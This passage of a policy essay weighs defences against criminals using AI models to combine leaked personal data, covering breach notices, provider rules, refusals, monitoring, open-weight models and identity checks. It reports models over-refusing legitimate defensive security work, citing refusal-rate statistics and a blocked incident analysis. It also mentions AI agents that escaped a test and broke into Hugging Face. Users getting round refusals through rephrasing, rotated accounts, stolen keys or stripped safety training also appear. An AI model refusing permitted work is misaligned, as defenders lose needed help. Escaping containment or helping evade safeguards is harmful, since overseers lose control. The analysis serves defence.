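The simplest way to fill the gap would be to require firms to notify people whenever earlier leaks could make a new one dangerous. So many email addresses have already leaked that this rule would cover almost every breach, and people who get warnings every month may stop reading them. Notices do seem to help somewhat. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American notification laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. But those laws mostly covered data such as social security numbers, so the estimate doesn't show that people would benefit from notices about records that are dangerous only when combined with others.

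A further notice would be useful only if it told people what to do. Customers can't change their order history as they can a password, but the garden centre could warn them that a caller who knows what they bought may not be from the garden centre. That warning is specific enough to act on and would take little more than an email to send.

A broad duty also has no natural limit, because almost any fact could complete somebody's profile. Critics make the same objection to mosaic theory. Legislators could avoid this by naming particular combinations, such as contact details with recent purchases, or job titles with direct phone numbers. Firms would then know which combinations the duty covered, though legislators would need to update the list regularly as criminals found new uses for old data.

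The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Under a broad duty, the garden centre's obligations would depend on how careless other companies had been, perhaps years earlier. If two firms lost identical files, the one whose customers had been in more leaks would face higher costs. A firm might also have to search through stolen records to find out whether its customers had been in other leaks, which would create new copies of the data and new profiles to steal.

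Under personal injury law, a careless driver who hits someone with unusually fragile bones has to pay for all the harm, even if a stronger person would have been unhurt. By the same reasoning, a careless company could owe more to customers whom earlier leaks have made vulnerable. But this principle only determines how much a wrongdoer pays after causing an injury, so it doesn't require companies to find out beforehand which customers are vulnerable.

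Under a narrower duty, a firm would have to consider only what it could easily find out, for example from a breach-checking service or a regulator's list of dangerous combinations. Regulators are better placed to draw up that list than an individual firm such as a garden centre, because they receive reports from many companies. The EU's proposal would give regulators this task but also reduce the number of reports they receive.

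## What model providers and data holders can do

Breach law mostly takes effect after records have leaked. Other measures could interrupt an attack at a particular step. A model provider can try to stop its model from reading stolen files, a shop can store records in a form that is hard to link to other data, and an employer can cancel passwords before a criminal uses them. Joan Tranter's bank can stop treating her date of birth as proof that a caller is Joan. Some measures would reduce the harm a model adds much more than others, and some cause more trouble for honest users.

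### Provider rules and refusals

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict profiling, Anthropic mostly according to the user's purpose and OpenAI according to whether the user has authorisation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to compile dossiers or unmask anonymous people in order to harass, surveil or harm them. It also forbids combining personal data into profiles for sale or disclosure without people's agreement, if this serves another prohibited use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid users to compromise people's privacy by aggregating or profiling their private information without authorisation.

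This difference affects people who investigate breaches. The victims of a leak haven't authorised anyone to read it, so a strict reading of OpenAI's rule might stop an investigator from using a model to work out whom to warn. The investigator could argue that a warning protects privacy, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners. Anthropic's rule restricts investigators less, but a thief can lie about their purpose.

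Providers can enforce their rules only if they can detect violations, which is hard to do from single requests. This is probably why models blocked almost none of the profiling agent's requests when Chen and colleagues instructed them to refuse such work.

A criminal going through the files from Joan's employer might ask a model to summarise a memo, list the phone numbers in an email, or judge whether two descriptions fit the same person. Lawyers, auditors and personnel departments make the same requests every day, so a stricter filter would refuse many of theirs too. A persistent user can also learn from refusals what to rephrase. In a case Anthropic describes, the operator of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building the platform.

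### Monitoring and shared reports

A provider that monitors a whole account has more evidence of misuse, since it can see that someone summarised 40,000 memos and then matched the names in them to private phone numbers. There is good evidence that providers act on what they see. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts, only some of those it had banned, that were banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of these users had combined leaked data, or how many others went undetected.

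Bans can also come late. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers from mobile operators' data. Banning such a user doesn't delete the software or the dossiers. In another case, Anthropic banned someone who was testing leaked passwords on security cameras, but the company could not confirm what had happened outside its platform, according to the AI Incident Database.

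Banned users can return under other names. Anthropic found that one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Others use stolen API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model at the owner's expense. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the activity seemed to come from the keys' owners.

Companies can stop misuse before it starts by sharing information with each other. Anthropic (2025) describes a North Korean group that created four accounts using internet addresses and domains that Google and another company had already reported. Automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others without submitting any requests. But the group has since compromised more than 140 victims by other means, so the ban may have prevented little harm.

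Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. Anthropic keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. A breach investigator who gives the model leaked records therefore creates another copy of them, which somebody could steal.

### Models without a provider

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Nobody can monitor its users or close their accounts, and people can remove its safety training. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argues that attackers don't need to trick a model into helping, because they can choose one that doesn't refuse. It also says that open-weight models are nearly as good at reasoning as the best hosted ones.

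If open-weight models can aggregate leaked data nearly as well as hosted ones, provider safeguards can remove only a small part of the harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, pooled leaks led to three victims with conventional tools and nine with a model. Suppose that model was the best hosted one, and an open-weight model would lead to eight. Perfect safeguards on every hosted model would then prevent one of the six extra victims. If the open-weight model led to only five, they would prevent four. The value of the safeguards therefore depends on the gap between the two kinds of model, which an evaluator can measure by giving both the same invented leaks.

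That value may be greater because some criminals who could easily use a chatbot may not know how to run their own model, although others could sell them access to one.

### What refusals cost investigators

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted to use a model to reconstruct the agents' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model providers' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

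Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, though Hugging Face doesn't say by how much. The switch also kept the exposed passwords inside the company. Hugging Face advises other firms to have such a model ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards.

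Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured the problem using 2,390 real exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
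| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Vocabulary seems to explain much of this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the paper behind these figures, found that models refused requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Saying that the work was authorised also increased refusals, and removing such statements cut the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%.

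A better approach is to check who the user is, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a security worker getting approval a few days after applying. That wait is reasonable for routine work but too long during a break-in, so firms would have to apply in advance.

Customer tables and office memos contain few words associated with attacks, so filters that react to such words should rarely stop anyone from using a model to identify and warn victims, or to profile them. Current safeguards may be hindering the study of break-ins much more than the misuse of stolen data.

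### Using a model to find the real victims

*A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt* (Hunt, 2026) shows how a model can help the people who warn victims. A gang had published data from Carhartt, an American clothing company, with 24.9 million distinct email addresses. Hunt asked an AI agent to examine the files, and within half an hour it found strong evidence that many of the customers were fictitious. In a sample, the customers' birth years were spread evenly from 1924 to 1992, and no more customers came from the United States than from Lesotho. The company had apparently stored test data beside its real records.

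Hunt found further problems by reading the addresses himself. Some staff appeared three times under different versions of the company's domain, and 288,982 addresses began with "deactivate-". After he and the agent removed the fictitious and duplicate entries, 12.9 million addresses remained, so the original headline figure would have made the breach look nearly twice as large.

The agent reported no difficulty with safeguards. Hunt says the agent greatly speeds up such work, but he didn't time himself without it. A criminal could use the same method to remove junk from a leak, and a filter could not easily distinguish that from what Hunt did.

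### Giving leaks less to join

A company can't leak data it never collected. If an online shop offers Joan a birthday discount, it needs her birth month but not the full date. Golle calculated that removing just the day from a birth date makes far fewer people unique.

Deleting old records sooner also helps, but the gain can be small, as the Carhartt data shows. Of the 288,982 deactivated addresses, 285,808 also appeared in records not marked as deactivated. Deleting every deactivated record would have kept only 3,174 addresses out of the leak, about one in 4,000 of the total. The benefit is greater when someone has really left. If the gardening forum had deleted Joan's account in 2012, her old password might never have leaked. However, companies need to keep some old records for refunds, taxes and disputes.

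The remaining records are harder to join if they use different identifiers for the same person. For example, when somebody signs in to several websites through one identity service, the service can give each site a different code for that person. Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe this as a way to stop sites from matching their users. It works only if the sites don't also ask for the same email address.

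A company can use a similar method for its own tables when analysts need to know that two orders came from the same customer but not who the customer was. It can replace each email address with a code calculated from the address and a secret key stored elsewhere. A thief who steals the table but not the key can't use the codes to join it to other leaks. If the codes were calculated from the addresses alone, the thief could calculate them for a list of known addresses and look for matches, much as California's deletion system finds people in brokers' files. The drawback is that staff can't look up a customer by email in that table.

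Individuals can use masked email addresses, which are random addresses that forward messages to a real one. These are better than tags, which Joan creates by adding the shop's name after a plus sign in her usual address. A tag can show her which company leaked the address, but a simple script can remove it. Even tags are rare. Hunt's agent found about 1,150 people with Carhartt tags, or one in 11,000, so measures that depend on customers' efforts may protect very few. Email services and browsers could reach many more people by offering a masked address whenever someone fills in a form.

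A separate email address also achieves little if the phone number, password or username is the same. Martens and colleagues' conventional method still linked many records that had different email addresses. Even if Joan uses a new password for each shop, she still has to give the same home address for deliveries.

Employers can remove unnecessary details from what they publish, including hidden data in files. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the 49 images their agent collected still contained details such as the photographer, camera or location. Based on the Braunschweig phishing experiment, BIFOLD also recommends making personal information harder to link, but the experiment didn't test whether this reduces clicks.

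### Cancelling passwords and sessions

Joan's employer can disable a stolen password, but it must also end the sessions that were open on her computer. A session cookie shows a website that somebody has already logged in, so a thief who copies it may not need the password or the second login check. When infostealers copied login sessions for Claude, Anthropic cancelled the stolen sessions and removed saved payment methods, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*.

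A fast response matters because attackers can move quickly. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers also create new keys and accounts that keep working after the victim replaces the stolen ones, so the victim has to find and cancel those too.

Companies are often slow to warn people whose data has leaked. Hunt (2026) complains in *1000 Data Breaches Later, the Disclosure Lag Is Worse Than Ever* about a company that took 45 days, and argues that extracting the email addresses and sending an early warning is easy. Firms can also check for leaked data themselves instead of waiting for a warning. Hunt shows in *Here's What Agentic AI Can Do With Have I Been Pwned's APIs* that AI agents can now query Have I Been Pwned directly.

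In 2019, researchers at Google and Stanford reported that only 26% of their alerts about exposed passwords led users to choose a new password. A company that forces the change protects everyone whose password it knows to be exposed, but temporarily locks some people out. NIST's current guidelines, published in 2025, require a change when there is evidence that a password has leaked, but not at regular intervals.

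### Identity checks that don't rely on personal facts

Joan can't change her date of birth, so every leak that contains it will help fraudsters for the rest of her life if her bank keeps accepting it over the phone as proof of identity. Once the bank stops, every leaked copy loses that use immediately, including copies that criminals have held for ten years. The same is true of her mother's maiden name and her first school. This is one of the few defences that work on data that has already leaked, and it works equally well whether the fraudster uses a model or a search tool. All four cells fall to zero for fraud that depends on passing such a check.

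NIST's guidelines no longer allow answers to personal questions as proof of identity or as a way to log in. They apply to the online services of American federal agencies, so they don't bind Joan's bank, but many companies use them as a model.

Figures that Google published in 2019 show how much the type of check can matter. Questions about personal facts, such as where the user last signed in, stopped as few as 10% of phishing attacks. A prompt on the user's own phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. Security keys, small devices that a user plugs in or taps, stopped all the attacks in the study.

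Security keys and passkeys resist phishing because they check the website's address before responding, so even a convincing imitation of the bank's website gets nothing it can use. But neither stops a thief from copying an open session, and people lose their devices. If the bank then restores access to anyone who knows Joan's date of birth, a thief who has found that date can get into her account. Asking for a scan of her passport instead gives the bank another sensitive record that could leak. Banks also need an alternative for customers who have no smartphone or passport.

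Joan's employer can protect her from the fraudulent IT desk by having her hang up and ring the switchboard on a number she already has, however much the caller knows about her. For payments, staff would ring the supplier or the manager before sending the money. A more accurate profile doesn't help a fraudster if the second call exposes the fraud. Each check takes a few minutes, so a firm might require it only for new bank details and large payments. BIFOLD recommends that training include personalised attacks, and that employers assume some accounts will be compromised anyway and limit what any one account can do.

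### Choosing defences with an uplift measurement

A large uplift in linking is a reason to use separate identifiers, but an evaluator should test them before recommending them. Suppose 1,000 people appear in both a shop's leak and an employer's leak. The table uses invented figures to show how many of them an attacker could link. With only one leak there is nothing to link, so the last column is the aggregation uplift.

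| Details that appear in both leaks | Linked with conventional tools | Linked with a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, phone number, name and town | 950 | 960 | 10 |
| Phone number, name and town | 900 | 930 | 30 |
| Name and town | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Town | 5 | 30 | 25 |

Separate email addresses alone would protect only 30 people from an attacker with a model, because the phone number would still link their records. Adding separate phone numbers would protect another 430. Far fewer people would then be exposed, but the uplift would be at its highest, because the model could still use names and towns where conventional tools mostly failed. The shop could reduce the remaining 500 only by also keeping fewer descriptive details.

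Cancelling stolen credentials quickly matters more when a model makes sorting stolen data much faster. Suppose a gang holds 10,000 infostealer logs, 20 of them valuable, and uses each valuable one as soon as it finds it. Its staff can read 500 logs a day in random order, while a model can read all 10,000 in a day.

| Time until firms cancel the passwords and sessions | Victims if people read the logs | Victims if a model reads them |
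|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 | 20 |
| 1 day | 1 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 |

Cutting the delay from ten days to one provides most of the benefit when a gang reads the leaked data by hand, but it saves nobody when the gang uses a model, so firms then have to act within hours. For a stolen memo, firms can similarly change the arrangements it describes. If Joan's employer lowers her payment limit or adds a second approver, the gang gains much less from finding the memo quickly.

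Neither measure would help much if the uplift came from inference, because Joan can't cancel what a model has inferred about her. Better identity checks and second calls would then deserve priority. They would be worth having even if the model added nothing, since a fraudster with conventional tools can already phone Joan and recite her old password.
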